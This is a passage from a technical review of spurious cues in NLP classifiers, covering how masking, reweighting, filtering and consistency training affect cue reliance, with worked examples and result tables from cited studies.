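A more basic problem is that testing each part of the input separately can miss a cue that appears only when the parts are combined. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, showed this by adding code words to SNLI, one to each premise and one to each hypothesis. If the premise had A, then B in the hypothesis meant entailment, F meant contradiction and D meant neutral. If the premise had C, the same three letters indicated different labels. Each code word appeared equally often with each label, so a classifier that saw only the premise or only the hypothesis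 couldn't use the code words to predict the label, but one that saw both could get every example right.

Masks could also act as code words. Suppose a developer masks the same list of words in premises and hypotheses, and for every label, half of the premises and half of the hypotheses contain a mask. In entailment pairs, the hypothesis has a mask exactly when the premise does, perhaps because entailed hypotheses tend to repeat words from the premise. In other pairs, whether the hypothesis has a mask is unrelated to whether the premise does. Every check on the hypotheses alone could find no cue, yet a mask in only one of the two sentences would rule out entailment. A mask-pattern classifier that receives both sentences would find this cue, but it would still miss one that combines a mask in the hypothesis with an ordinary word in the premise.

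Real data contain such combinations. Feng and colleagues trained a BERT classifier on SNLI hypotheses alone, and it reached 70.1% accuracy. Adding just the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, which corresponds to solving 15% of the "hard" examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. In one of these, the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying" and the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera. The classifier predicted entailment from the hypothesis alone but correctly predicted contradiction when it was also given the word "camera", apparently because children in captions with that word are usually smiling.

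Feng and colleagues consider the extra noun useless to a human reader, so they attribute the whole improvement to artifacts. That seems too strict. In another of their examples, the noun is "train" and the hypothesis says that a boy is playing with toys. The premise mentions a toy train, so the noun gives a reader at least a weak reason to choose entailment.

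## Testing what the trained classifier relies on instead

Tests of the data show which cues are available, but not which ones a classifier will use. If masking hides "sleeping", the classifier may learn more about how the premise and the hypothesis relate, or it may rely more on another spurious cue, such as "not". Testing only its response to "sleeping" would not show which had happened.

### One known cue and one hidden cue

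Ravichander, Stacey and Rei (2023), in *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?*, planted two cues in each of six datasets. They treated one cue as known and the other as hidden, trained BERT with methods that discourage reliance on the known cue, and measured how closely its predictions followed each cue.

Three of the tasks use pairs of ten-number sequences. Depending on the task, the classifier has to decide whether the first sequence starts with the greater number, whether its first five numbers have the greater sum, or whether the first five numbers of either sequence add up to a multiple of 7, 11 or 13. The other three are simplified versions of NLI that require recognising synonyms, working out statements with "and" and "or", or deciding who "he" refers to in "The sniper shot the terrorist because he had orders".

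In the number tasks, the known cue is an extra 1 in one of the sequences, and the hidden cue is that both sequences end in the same number. Each cue goes with one label and has a counterpart that goes with the other. The known cue's counterpart is an extra 2, and the hidden cue's is matching second-to-last numbers. Without these counterparts, the absence of the 1 would itself have become a cue, just as the absence of a mask can.

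In the test data, neither cue was related to the correct label. Ravichander and colleagues measured the share of predictions that matched the label a cue suggested. A classifier that ignores the cue should score about 0.5, and one that always follows it scores 1. The table shows the results before and after reweighting, which reduces the influence in training of examples whose label the known cue gives away. The last column shows accuracy on examples with neither cue.

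| Task | Follows known cue | Follows hidden cue | Accuracy without cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greater number | 0.986 → 0.501 | 0.534 → 0.590 | 94.5% → 94.0% |
| Greater sum | 0.978 → 0.499 | 0.606 → 0.904 | 83.0% → 80.1% |
| Factorization | 0.979 → 0.501 | 0.687 → 0.995 | 49.9% → 49.9% |
| Synonyms | 0.902 → 0.486 | 0.750 → 0.999 | 67.6% → 67.1% |
| "And" and "or" | 0.847 → 0.492 | 0.637 → 0.904 | 100% → 99.7% |
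| Pronouns | 0.924 → 0.474 | 0.727 → 1.000 | 50.2% → 51.1% |

In the factorization task, BERT switched almost completely to the hidden cue and learned nothing about divisibility. A developer who tested it only on examples where the known cue is misleading would still have seen a large improvement. Before reweighting, BERT followed the known cue 97.9% of the time, so it could have classified at most about 4% of these examples correctly. After reweighting, its predictions were unrelated to the known cue, so it would have classified about half of them correctly.

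The switch was smallest in the greater-number task, which BERT could do well. Ravichander and colleagues think that a classifier relies less on the hidden cue when the task is easier. That fits most of their results, but not those from the task with "and" and "or". In that task, BERT was almost always right when neither cue was present, yet after reweighting it followed the hidden cue in 90.4% of the examples that contained it. If the cue was misleading in half of these examples, BERT got at most about 60% of them right. A classifier that is accurate on text without cues may therefore still follow a cue when one appears.

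They also tested product of experts, which trains the classifier together with a model that uses only the known cue. This increased reliance on the hidden cue in all six tasks, though only from 0.606 to 0.627 for greater sums. The third method, confidence regularization, trains a classifier to be less certain when the known cue reveals the label. Reliance on the hidden cue rose in three tasks (from 0.687 to 0.760 for factorization, for example) and fell in the other three. Ravichander and colleagues write that debiasing consistently increased this reliance, but in their results that is true only of the other two methods. With confidence regularization, BERT still followed the known cue 68.3% of the time in the pronoun task, and its accuracy at finding the greater number fell to 85.5%.

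The researchers also compared methods on the synonym task, including filtering, which removes every training example that contains the known cue. Each cue suggested the correct label only 90% of the time, and the researchers varied the dataset size, the frequency of the cues and the share of wrong labels. As they added wrong labels, classifiers trained on filtered data relied on the hidden cue more than those trained with any other method. The known cue never appeared in their training data, so they could not have learned to use it. Filtering was also hurt most when the cues were common, because it left few examples to learn from.

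Removing a cue can still help if the model can learn the task. In a version of the greater-number task without a hidden cue, reweighting raised BERT's accuracy from 86.7% to 95.5%. In the versions of the factorization and pronoun tasks without a hidden cue, accuracy stayed close to 50% with every method, so BERT had no better method to use in place of the cue. A newer and larger model, DeBERTa-large, behaved much like BERT on the three language tasks.

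None of these experiments tested word masking. Filtering is the closest comparison, since in both cases the classifier never sees the known cue in training. But masking keeps the rest of each text, including any other cues, and adds the mask itself as a possible cue. This suggests, but does not show, that a switch to another cue is at least as plausible after masking. In *MiMu*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) raise a similar concern about randomly hiding parts of the input from a model's attention, because the parts that stay visible may contain stronger shortcuts. The experiment behind their concern used photos with misleading backgrounds and watermarks, not text.

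The planted cues were also easier to study than those in real datasets. Real datasets contain many weaker cues that overlap, and nobody has a complete list of them. The experiments show that a classifier can switch cues, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Comparing usual and unusual labels

Serrano and colleagues developed a test that works with ordinary held-back data and many cues at once. It relies on the fact that even a strong cue sometimes occurs with the wrong label. A classifier that uses the cue should do better on the usual examples than on the exceptions. The test has four steps:

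1. For each label, list the 50 words with the highest z-scores in the training data, leaving out very common words such as "the".
2. Find the test examples that contain a listed word. Put an example in the usual group if it has the label that goes with the word and in the unusual group if it has another label. An example with several listed words can belong to both groups.
3. Count the classifier's correct predictions in each group.
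4. Work out how often the usual group would have at least this many correct predictions if the same total were spread over both groups at random.

The fourth step gives the p-value. The method is called a permutation test because it covers every way of rearranging the correct and incorrect predictions. A formula gives the exact p-value without any shuffling.

In a constructed example, "sleeping" occurs in ten test hypotheses, of which six are contradictions. The classifier gets all six contradictions right but only one of the other four. There are 120 ways to distribute seven correct predictions over ten examples. In four of them, all six contradictions are correct and so is one other example:

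p = 4 / 120 = 0.033

A gap this large would therefore arise by chance about 3% of the time. Combining all the listed words into two large groups makes the test much more sensitive and avoids correcting for hundreds of separate tests, but the combined test can't show which words are responsible for the gap. Like a z-score, a p-value doesn't measure the size of the effect.

The test also assumes that the two groups would be equally difficult for an unbiased classifier. Serrano and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. "Favorite" is one of the strongest cues for the neutral label in SNLI, since a photo caption rarely reveals what somebody likes best. Examples that pair "favorite" with another label may be odd or mislabelled, so even a classifier that ignored the word could get them wrong more often.

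### Balanced words and unbalanced word pairs

Serrano and colleagues then tried to remove the cues from the training data by weighting the examples. They chose the weights so that, for each word, the total weights of the three labels were as close to equal as possible. They did this for all words that occurred in at least 100 examples (3,866 words in SNLI). The text stayed the same, but an entailment containing "sleeping" counted for more in training than a contradiction containing it.

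They measured imbalance as the average difference between a label's share of the weight for a word and the share it should have. Reweighting reduced the imbalance for SNLI, for the Quora question pairs and for QNLI, in which a classifier decides whether a sentence answers a question. But it raised the imbalance on MultiNLI from 0.022 to 0.084, so they trained no classifiers on that dataset.

The table shows the effect on single words, on 200 randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring words, and on RoBERTa-large. The p-value for RoBERTa-large is the highest from three training runs, so it is the weakest evidence of bias among them.

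| Dataset | Imbalance of words | Imbalance of word pairs | Highest p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 0.057 → 0.040 | 0.059 → 0.122 | 2.2 × 10⁻²³ → 3.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| QNLI | 0.042 → 0.012 | 0.134 → 0.173 | 0.053 → 0.76 |
| Quora pairs | 0.154 → 0.047 | 0.215 → 0.224 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁷ → 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

For QNLI, the test no longer gave good evidence that the classifiers used the listed words, though the earlier evidence had been mixed. For the other two datasets, the evidence was weaker than before but still very strong. Accuracy on held-back data changed by only about a point, so an ordinary accuracy test would have revealed little about the classifiers' reliance on these words.

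The remaining bias could have come from RoBERTa's pretraining. To test this, Serrano and colleagues trained LSTMs, an older kind of network, on the reweighted data alone. All of these were biased too, with p-values of at most 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so pretraining can't be the whole explanation. On the Quora pairs, the evidence of bias was stronger after reweighting than before.

One possible reason is that reweighting doesn't add variety. If "sleeping" occurs in 80 contradictions and only 10 entailments, reweighting can make the 10 entailments count as much as the 80 contradictions, but the classifier still has only 10 entailments with the word to learn from. It may therefore generalise less well to new entailments that contain it.

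The other explanation is that word pairs became stronger cues. Suppose "sleeping" also occurs in 10 neutral hypotheses, and that "sleeping dog" occurs in 4 of the contradictions, 5 of the entailments and 1 of the neutral hypotheses. Before reweighting, half of the examples with "sleeping dog" are entailments. To balance "sleeping", each entailment and each neutral hypothesis needs eight times the weight of a contradiction. The share of entailments among examples with "sleeping dog" is then:

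(5 × 8) / (4 × 1 + 5 × 8 + 1 × 8) = 40 / 52 = 77%

In this constructed example, balancing the word makes the pair a much better cue. Serrano and colleagues suggest that classifiers learn such pairs and, along with them, the bias towards the single words.

Their measurements only partly support this. They chose the word pairs at random, so many were probably rare. A single heavily weighted example can distort the balance of a rare pair, and a classifier would gain little from learning such a pair. They also didn't test whether the classifiers used the pairs. Word pairs also became more imbalanced for QNLI, where the bias in RoBERTa-large seemed to go away, so more imbalance in the data doesn't always lead to more bias in the model.

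Masking doesn't change the weight of any example, so this mechanism doesn't apply to it. But masking can also make a combination more predictive than its parts, as with "not [MASK]". The permutation test works for pairs as well as single words, so a developer could add such combinations to the list.

### Cue switching in larger language models

Recent experiments with larger models mostly concern chatbots, and none of those described here involved masked words. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing switching between cues in *Reward Bias Substitution*. They trained the language model Llama-3.2-3B to write answers that a reward model scores highly. Reward models often favour long answers, so in some runs the team subtracted a length penalty from the score.

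With the strongest penalty, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens. However, the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions and its tendency to give in to users who disagreed with it stayed the same. The same training without a penalty changed neither confidence nor factual accuracy, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

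The experiment is good evidence that suppressing one feature can change another that nobody targeted. It is weaker evidence for Lamparth and colleagues' conclusion that the model switched from length to confidence as a way of scoring well with the reward model. Some of the change has a simpler explanation. Expressions of doubt take up space, so a model pushed to be brief may drop them for that reason alone, and a short answer leaves less room to work out a fact.

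They also examined 30 published works on reducing such biases. None reported the measurements needed to rule out a switch, including how untargeted features had changed in the trained model's answers.

In *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) tested four methods for reducing stereotypes on ten language models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. They targeted stereotypes about gender, race, religion or profession, one kind at a time, and then measured all four kinds to look for side effects. The score for the targeted kind improved significantly in 20.6% of cases, while scores for the other kinds got significantly worse in 31.5% of cases. The score also measures whether a model prefers sensible sentences to irrelevant ones, so the 31.5% may include cases where the method damaged the model generally rather than replacing one stereotype with another.

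Suppressing a cue can also reverse its effect. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) gave five reward models correct and incorrect answers to school maths problems, with a short and a wordy version of each correct answer. An older model favoured wordy answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had chosen training data to remove that preference, were worse at picking the correct answer when it was wordy. Similarly, after Ravichander and colleagues applied confidence regularization to BERT on the synonym task, it followed the known cue only 41.8% of the time and chose the opposite label in the other 58.2% of cases. Both results would pass as successes in a test for the original bias alone.

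A repair can also be narrower than it looks, even without a switch. In *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity*, Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) trained two language models, with about 2 and 8 billion parameters, to give the same answer to multiple-choice questions with and without a hint such as "I believe the answer is B". All four training methods made the models follow wrong hints of this kind less often, but had a weaker effect on five other kinds of hint.

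In training, the hint always came before the question. One method removed 82% of the larger model's tendency to follow wrong hints placed before the answer options, but only 17% when the hints came after the options. Correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones, so the models had learned to give hints less weight rather than to judge whether they were correct. An NLI classifier would fail in the same way if it stopped treating "not" as a cue for contradiction by ignoring the word altogether, even where it reverses the meaning of a sentence.

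### A test for a classifier trained on masked text

To check whether masking makes a classifier switch to different cues, a developer can train one classifier on the original text and another on the masked text, then test both on the same unmasked, held-out examples. For each cue, they compare accuracy on examples where the cue suggests the correct label with accuracy on examples where it suggests a wrong one. The table shows invented results for two NLI classifiers, with accuracy on the first kind of example before the slash and on the second kind after it.

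| Cue | Trained on original text | Trained on masked text |
|---|---|---|
| Words on the masking list | 94% / 76% | 89% / 84% |
| "Not" | 92% / 82% | 95% / 73% |
| Word overlap | 93% / 75% | 93% / 74% |
| All examples | 88% | 88% |

Masking reduced the gap for the listed words from 18 points to 5, but the gap for "not" grew from 10 points to 22. The accuracy on all examples doesn't show either change. A challenge set built around the listed words would show only the improvement from 76% to 84%. Word overlap, which the masking list doesn't cover, is as much of a problem as before.

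A gap in one classifier can arise because the exceptions are harder, as with "favorite". Comparing two classifiers on the same examples largely solves this problem, because the examples are equally difficult for both. A difference between the two classifiers can still be due to chance. If 200 examples contain "not" and have a label other than contradiction, an accuracy of 73% has a standard error of about 3 points. Two training runs on the same data can also differ, so the developer should repeat the training several times.

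Larger models need such tests too. Sun and Troitskii (2026), in *Shortcuts in the Tail*, compared groups of examples in a similar way for three language models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on data about toxic comments, NLI, fact verification and paraphrases, all three were more accurate on the groups that fit a known cue than on the others. The researchers also added a marker to every negative film review in a dataset and to none of the positive ones. Fine-tuning on these reviews reduced the smallest model's accuracy on balanced test data from about 87% to about 51%. A mask that occurs with only one label could do similar damage. But the study measured only one cue per dataset, so it could not have detected a switch to another cue.

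The list of cues to test should include the words that the developer considered masking but kept, the words that most often occur next to a mask, any pairs that failed the earlier counts, and features of the whole text such as length and word overlap. To look for cues that nobody has thought of, the developer can run the permutation test on the 50 unmasked words with the highest z-scores for each label in the masked data. This search will still miss cues that don't depend on single words.

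A classifier that generally favors one label can look as if it relies on a cue. In the invented results, the examples where "not" suggests the correct label are all contradictions, so a classifier that predicts contradiction too often would do well on them and badly on the rest. The developer can check for this with examples that don't contain "not". If the classifier trained on masked text labels 88% of the contradictions and 86% of the other examples in this set correctly, a preference for contradiction explains little of the 22-point gap.

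A preference for one label can also cause the opposite mistake, by making a classifier appear to resist cues for the other labels. One of Gupta and colleagues' models answered D to 54% of the questions when given no hint. It seemed to resist wrong hints well, but much of this was because it often chose D whatever the hint. A stricter count left out questions whose correct answer was D and treated every wrong answer as following the hint. By that count, the training had removed only 18% of the problem for hints just after the options. A classifier trained on masked text could likewise appear to resist "not" if it had become less likely to predict contradiction in general.

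These comparisons show that errors are correlated with a cue, but not that the cue causes them. Where a gap has grown, counterfactual edits like those of Ravuru and Srivastava can test whether the cue is the cause.

A similar edit can test the mask itself. The developer replaces a harmless word in each unmasked hypothesis with [MASK], such as by changing "a man on a wooden bench" to "a man on a [MASK] bench". The correct label stays the same, so a consistent rise in the predicted probability of contradiction would suggest that the classifier treats the mask as a cue. As a control, the developer can run the same edited hypotheses through the classifier trained on the original text, whose training data contained no masks. Repeating the test with harmless words that come directly after "not" would show whether "not [MASK]" has an additional effect.

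## Training on the original text alongside masked copies

A classifier that trains only on masked text can learn to associate [MASK] with a label, and it may then misjudge text without masks. One alternative is to keep every original example, make a masked copy of it and train the classifier to give similar predictions for both. If the classifier relies on a suspicious word such as "sleeping", its prediction will change when that word is masked, and the training penalises that change.

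### DBR step by step

Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *DBR*, applied this idea to BERT on MultiNLI, FEVER and the Quora question pairs. The name stands for divergence-based regularization. The method has five steps:

1. Fine-tune an ordinary BERT classifier, then use integrated gradients to score how strongly each token affects the probability of the correct label. Keep the three highest-scoring tokens in each text.
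2. Train a very small network to predict the label from those three tokens alone.
3. Measure how confident this network is about each example, using the variance of its probabilities, and rescale the result within each batch of 18 examples so that it runs from 0 to 1.
4. Make a copy of each text, masking the three tokens at random with that probability. The draw is repeated in every pass through the data.
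5. Train a new BERT classifier on the originals and the copies together.

For K labels, the variance in the third step is Σ(pⱼ − p̄)² / (K − 1). With three labels, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give a variance of 0.24, while 40%, 30% and 30% give 0.003. Li and colleagues assume that if three words are enough for a confident prediction, the example probably contains a shortcut. The rescaling is relative to the batch, so the example with the lowest variance is never masked, even if the network gives one of its labels a probability near 100%.

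The loss in the last step has two parts:

L = −log p(y) + λ × JSD(p, p′)

Here p is the prediction for the original text, p′ is the prediction for the masked copy, and y is the correct label. JSD is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It uses their average, m = (p + p′)/2:

JSD(p, p′) = ½ Σ p(k) log( p(k) / m(k) ) + ½ Σ p′(k) log( p′(k) / m(k) )

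It is zero if the two predictions are identical. The weight λ was 1.5 for MultiNLI and the Quora pairs and 3 for FEVER.

Suppose the classifier gives contradiction, the correct label, a probability of 90% for the original and 50% for the copy, with the rest split evenly between the other labels. The label loss is then 0.11 and the divergence is 0.10. With λ = 1.5, the total loss is 0.26.

Li and colleagues call this version soft masking. A simpler version, hard masking, masks all three tokens in every copy. They worry that hard masking also hides good reasons for a label, such as "excellent" in a film review.

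### Gains on the out-of-distribution tests

The table shows accuracy in percent. MultiNLI-hard contains examples that a hypothesis-only classifier gets wrong, and Symmetric FEVER comes in two versions.

| Test | Ordinary BERT | Hard masking | Soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.5 | 83.9 | 84.5 |
| HANS | 62.4 | 67.4 | 68.6 |
| MultiNLI-hard | 77.0 | 78.0 | 78.8 |
| FEVER | 85.6 | 85.4 | 86.4 |
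| Symmetric FEVER, first version | 55.1 | 55.1 | 59.2 |
| Symmetric FEVER, second version | 63.1 | 64.9 | 66.4 |
| Quora pairs | 91.0 | 90.3 | 90.7 |
| PAWS | 33.5 | 41.2 | 41.8 |

Soft masking improved accuracy on all five out-of-distribution tests while barely lowering it on ordinary data. Hard masking did not improve accuracy on the first version of Symmetric FEVER. That test has only 712 examples, so an accuracy of 59.2% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, and Li and colleagues don't report how much results varied between training runs.

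One debiasing method in the paper's table scored higher than DBR on HANS, at 68.7%, although the paper says DBR beat all the others. DBR's advantage is that it kept its accuracy on MultiNLI, where the other method fell to 81.8%.

The largest gains were on HANS and PAWS, which test word overlap and word order. On MultiNLI-hard, the most direct test of cues in the hypothesis, soft masking gained 1.8 points. Masking almost any word that occurs in both sentences reduces their overlap, so copies with randomly chosen words masked might also have helped on HANS. Li and colleagues did not test random masking, so we can't tell from their results how much the choice of words matters.

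### How the label can still reach the masked copy

DBR avoids the most direct form of leakage because it applies the label loss only to the original text. The classifier never learns to label unmasked text from a sample in which certain labels are rare, so a missing mask should not become a cue. Training also never pairs "not [MASK]" directly with a label.

However, DBR chooses the words using the correct label, so the masking can depend on the label. The small network's accuracy suggests that this matters. It labelled 97.25% of MultiNLI examples correctly from three tokens, while BERT got 84.5% on new examples with the complete text. The choice of tokens more likely gave away the label, although Li and colleagues take the 97.25% as evidence that the network measures shortcuts well. The test examples also came from the data on which the attribution model had trained for twelve epochs, so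 it may have memorised many of them. If so, a confident prediction from three tokens is weak evidence of whether a new text would contain a shortcut.

The penalty can also indirectly train the classifier to predict the label from the masked copy, because it pulls the copy's prediction towards the original's, which the label loss pulls towards the correct label. In the example with a total loss of 0.26, reducing the original's probability of contradiction from 90% to 70% would raise the total to 0.39, while raising the copy's from 50% to 80% would lower it to 0.12. Training therefore strongly pushes the classifier to get better at predicting the label of the masked text.

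The classifier can reduce the loss by making better use of the remaining words in the masked copy, which is the purpose of the method. But if masks tend to occur in contradictions, it can also learn to associate [MASK] with contradiction. It could then keep relying on "sleeping" in the original and on the mask in the copy, and both parts of the loss would be low. This is an inference from the loss, and no published measurement shows that DBR classifiers do it. This behavior is less likely than with a fixed word list, because texts with any label can contain masks and the attribution scores ignore whether a token counts for or against the correct label. Li and colleagues report no test for cues in the mask pattern. A simple test would be to train a classifier on only the mask patterns in the copies.

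Some of the masked words also matter to a sentence's meaning. Among the tokens selected from MultiNLI, "not", "no" and "never" are the most typical of contradiction. When DBR masks "not" in "The differential will not grow", the penalty is lower if the classifier makes the same prediction with and without the word. Soft masking makes this less frequent but doesn't prevent it.

### Separating good reasons from bad ones

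*C2L* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2022) tried to solve this problem by making two copies of each text. One masks a word that determines the label, which the paper calls causal, and the other masks a word that doesn't. For "the movie was boring", the first copy is "the movie was [MASK]", and the second might mask "movie" instead. The classifier should treat the second copy much like the original and the first one differently.

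To find a causal word, the method starts with the words with the largest gradients for the correct label. BERT, without fine-tuning on the task, generates four substitutes for the top candidate, and the classifier labels the four new sentences. If the predictions are evenly split between the labels, the word counts as causal. Otherwise, the method moves on to the next candidate. In the review "celebrity cameos do not automatically equal laughs", "celebrity" had the largest gradient, but the full procedure selected "not".

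The training loss adds a contrastive term to the ordinary label loss on the original text:

max(0, 1 + d(x, x⁺) − d(x, x⁻))

Here d is the distance between BERT's vectors for two texts, x⁺ is the copy without the unimportant word, and x⁻ is the copy without the causal word. The term is zero once x⁻ is at least one unit further from the original than x⁺ is.

Both copies contain a mask, so the classifier can't tell them apart by the mask's presence alone. It also isn't trained to predict a label for either copy. This matters for NLI because Choi and colleagues leave neutral examples out of the contrastive term, so every masked copy comes from an entailment or a contradiction. If the label loss applied to the copies, the classifier could learn that a mask rules out the neutral label.

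Choi and colleagues trained on about 1,700 film reviews and tested on reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the label. Accuracy rose from 89.3% with ordinary BERT to 92.6%. On rewritten NLI examples it rose from 52.7% to 54.5%, with a standard deviation of about 2 points across three runs, while accuracy on the original NLI examples fell from 77.4% to 76.2%. The gains were clearer when the classifier was trained on one kind of review and tested on another. For a classifier trained on food reviews, for example, the method raised accuracy on SST-2 film reviews from 74.4% to 77.5%. Without the check for causal words, accuracy was only 72.9%, so the gain in this case depended on the check.

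The check still depends on a classifier trained on the biased data. If that classifier relies on a director's name, replacing the name may change its predictions and make the name look causal. Asking for four substitutes protects against an occasional mistake but not a consistent bias.

### Masking what a trained model used

*MaskTune* (Asgari Taghanaki, Khani and colleagues, 2022), a method for images, applies the label loss directly to the masked copies. It trains a classifier as usual, masks the pixels that contribute most to the predicted class, and then trains for one more epoch on the masked images with the correct labels, so that the classifier has to rely on other evidence.

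In a collection of celebrity portraits, only 0.85% of the training images show blond men, and an ordinary classifier recognised the hair colour of 47.2% of blond men. MaskTune raised this to 78.0%, while average accuracy fell from 95.6% to 91.3%. The placement of the masks also affected accuracy. On handwritten digits with a misleading blue square, MaskTune reached 98.3% accuracy, compared with 59.1% when the masks were placed at random.

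Images with two misleading coloured patches needed a second round of masking. Accuracy on the biased test was 24.7% after the first round and 97.0% after a second round that kept the earlier masks. When each round started from the unmasked images, accuracy never rose above 31%. This resembles the switch between cues that Ravichander and colleagues saw in BERT, and it suggests that a developer who masks one set of words should then look for the next.

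MaskTune uses the predicted class to choose which pixels to mask. On a well-fitted training set that class is nearly always the correct label, so the masks could still leak the label. MaskTune also hides good evidence along with bad. Asgari Taghanaki and colleagues leave text to future work, but an earlier experiment on text gives some reason for caution. In *MASKER*, Moon, Mo and colleagues (2020) found that training BERT to predict labels for texts with masked keywords worked worse than training it to reconstruct the keywords from their context. Their full method also trains the classifier to be uncertain when most of the context is missing. It narrowed the accuracy gap between food and film reviews from 19.2 to 10.9 points. But when Choi and colleagues reran it with different data splits, its accuracy on film reviews was 78.3%, compared with 82.8% for ordinary BERT.

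### Masks in random places

If chance alone decides where the masks go, they can't carry information about the label. *A Simple but Tough-to-Beat Data Augmentation Approach for Natural Language Understanding* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2020) removes a random stretch of each text and uses a Jensen-Shannon penalty much like DBR's. It also applies the label loss to the copies, which is much safer here than it would be in DBR. On MultiNLI, the accuracy of RoBERTa's base version rose from 87.6% to 88.4%, but this gain in ordinary accuracy doesn't show whether the classifier relies less on spurious cues. A random gap can also remove the only word that justifies the label.

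Another weakness is that random masks often leave the strongest cue visible. Zhao and colleagues hide random positions from a model's attention. To try to compensate for this weakness, they train a second model to be less overconfident and align the first model's attention to the remaining positions with the second model's.

BERT's pretraining also masks tokens at random, before any labels are involved. Chiang (2021), in *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling*, argues that this already makes a classifier less dependent on spurious words. Let X₁ be a spurious word, X₂ its context and Π the probabilities that a perfect language model would assign to the possible words in that position. If the context fully determines the label Y, then:

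I(Π; Y) ≥ I(X₁; Y)

Once Π is known, the word adds no information about the context, and so none about the label. The classifier can therefore replace the actual word with the expected word, which depends on the whole context. The assumption often fails. For example, the context doesn't determine the label in "The man is not [MASK]".

To test the idea on hate speech, Chiang reset all of BERT's layers except the one that turns tokens into vectors, pretrained the reset layers on the task's own texts, and then fine-tuned the model. To make the cue strong, Chiang used training data in which every hateful post mentioned a minority group. The table shows how often the classifier wrongly flagged harmless posts that mention such a group.

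| Pretraining | False alarms |
|---|---|
| None | 46.3% |
| Tokens masked at random | 25.1% |
| The same, but identity words never masked | 32.5% |
| The same, but as many random tokens left unmasked | 25.7% |
| Identity words replaced with an "unknown" symbol | 21.7% |

The difference between the third and fourth rows, about 7 points, is the effect of masking the identity words. Pretraining helped a lot even without masking those words. Random masking doesn't remove the problem, since a quarter of these harmless posts still triggered a false alarm.

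### The same idea in language models

Consistency training, the method Gupta and colleagues tested against misleading hints, applies the same idea to chatbots. Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) report in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* that it made Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash less likely to adopt a user's mistaken beliefs. In *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024), training against one kind of bias also reduced eight others. The method needs a version of the prompt without the bias, which doesn't always exist. For example, answer options have to be listed in some order. Word overlap poses a similar problem for NLI, because removing it usually means rewriting the sentence.

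In the experiments by Gupta and colleagues, correct hints probably lost influence because a model can minimise every consistency objective they tested by ignoring all hints. They tried to fix this by using the correct answers to choose the training targets. Where a hint was right and the model's own answer was wrong, the model trained on the right answer. In the smaller of their two models, correct hints still lost slightly more influence than wrong ones. In the larger model, the change removed most of the training's benefit.

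Edited copies can also help without further training. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) use a second model to rewrite each new text once for every value of a known cue, for example producing a man's and a woman's version of the same biography, and then average the classifier's predictions. The classifier never trains on the edited texts, so it can't learn a new cue from them. The weights in the average must not depend on which version was the original, or the cue would affect the result again.

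Matton and colleagues prefer an equal average to a single neutral version, because a truly neutral text may be impossible to write. Under their assumptions, this average ranks texts as well as the best predictor that ignores the cue, although its probabilities may be too high or too low. They mainly assume that the rewriting changes nothing else that matters for the label. That is plausible for pronouns in a biography, but changing "not" in an NLI hypothesis would usually change the correct answer.

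## Reweighting, filtering or rewriting the examples

A developer can also leave every word visible and change which examples contain the suspicious words. This suits words like "not" that affect a sentence's meaning. If "not" occurs equally often with each label, the word alone doesn't help a classifier predict contradiction, but the classifier can still learn how "not" changes a sentence.

### Three ways to balance "not"

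Suppose a dataset has 10,000 hypotheses for each NLI label, and 1,000 of the 30,000 contain "not". Of these 1,000, 600 are contradictions, 200 are entailments and 200 are neutral, so "not" has a z-score of 17.9 for contradiction. Each method in the table reduces this z-score to zero.

| Method | Contradiction | Entailment | Neutral | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 600 | 200 | 200 | |
| Reweighting | 333 | 333 | 333 | the 1,000 examples are worth about 771 |
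| Dropping examples | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 examples lost |
| Adding examples | 600 | 600 | 600 | 800 examples to write |

(The figures for reweighting are total weights.)

With reweighting, each contradiction counts as 0.56 of an example and each of the others as 1.67. This keeps all the text, but uneven weights make the data less informative. The usual formula for the effective number of examples, (Σw)² / Σw², gives 771. A mislabelled entailment also counts three times as much as a mislabelled contradiction. In the experiments by Serrano and colleagues, balancing single words this way made many word pairs less balanced and left most classifiers biased.

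Dropping examples discards everything else the classifier could have learned from the 400 contradictions. When a word almost always appears with the same label, balancing the labels removes nearly all of its examples. Only 13 of the 2,381 SNLI training pairs with "nobody" are not contradictions, so a balanced set could keep at most 18 of those 2,381 pairs. Gardner and colleagues find it unsatisfying to throw out whole examples because of one word, and point out that this could effectively remove "nobody" from the data.

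New examples can be made by rewriting existing ones. The SNLI hypothesis "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks" contradicts a premise about a woman selling bamboo sticks. If the premise is changed so that she is giving the sticks away, it entails the hypothesis, and if it is changed so that she is only holding them, the pair is neutral. Rewriting the premises of 400 contradictions in both ways would produce the 800 missing examples. *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) reports that crowd workers in pilot studies took about four minutes per rewritten sentence. At that speed, 800 rewrites would take about 53 hours, plus the time to check the labels.

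None of these methods affects the 29,000 hypotheses without "not". Of these, 32.4% are contradictions, so the absence of the word remains a very weak cue.

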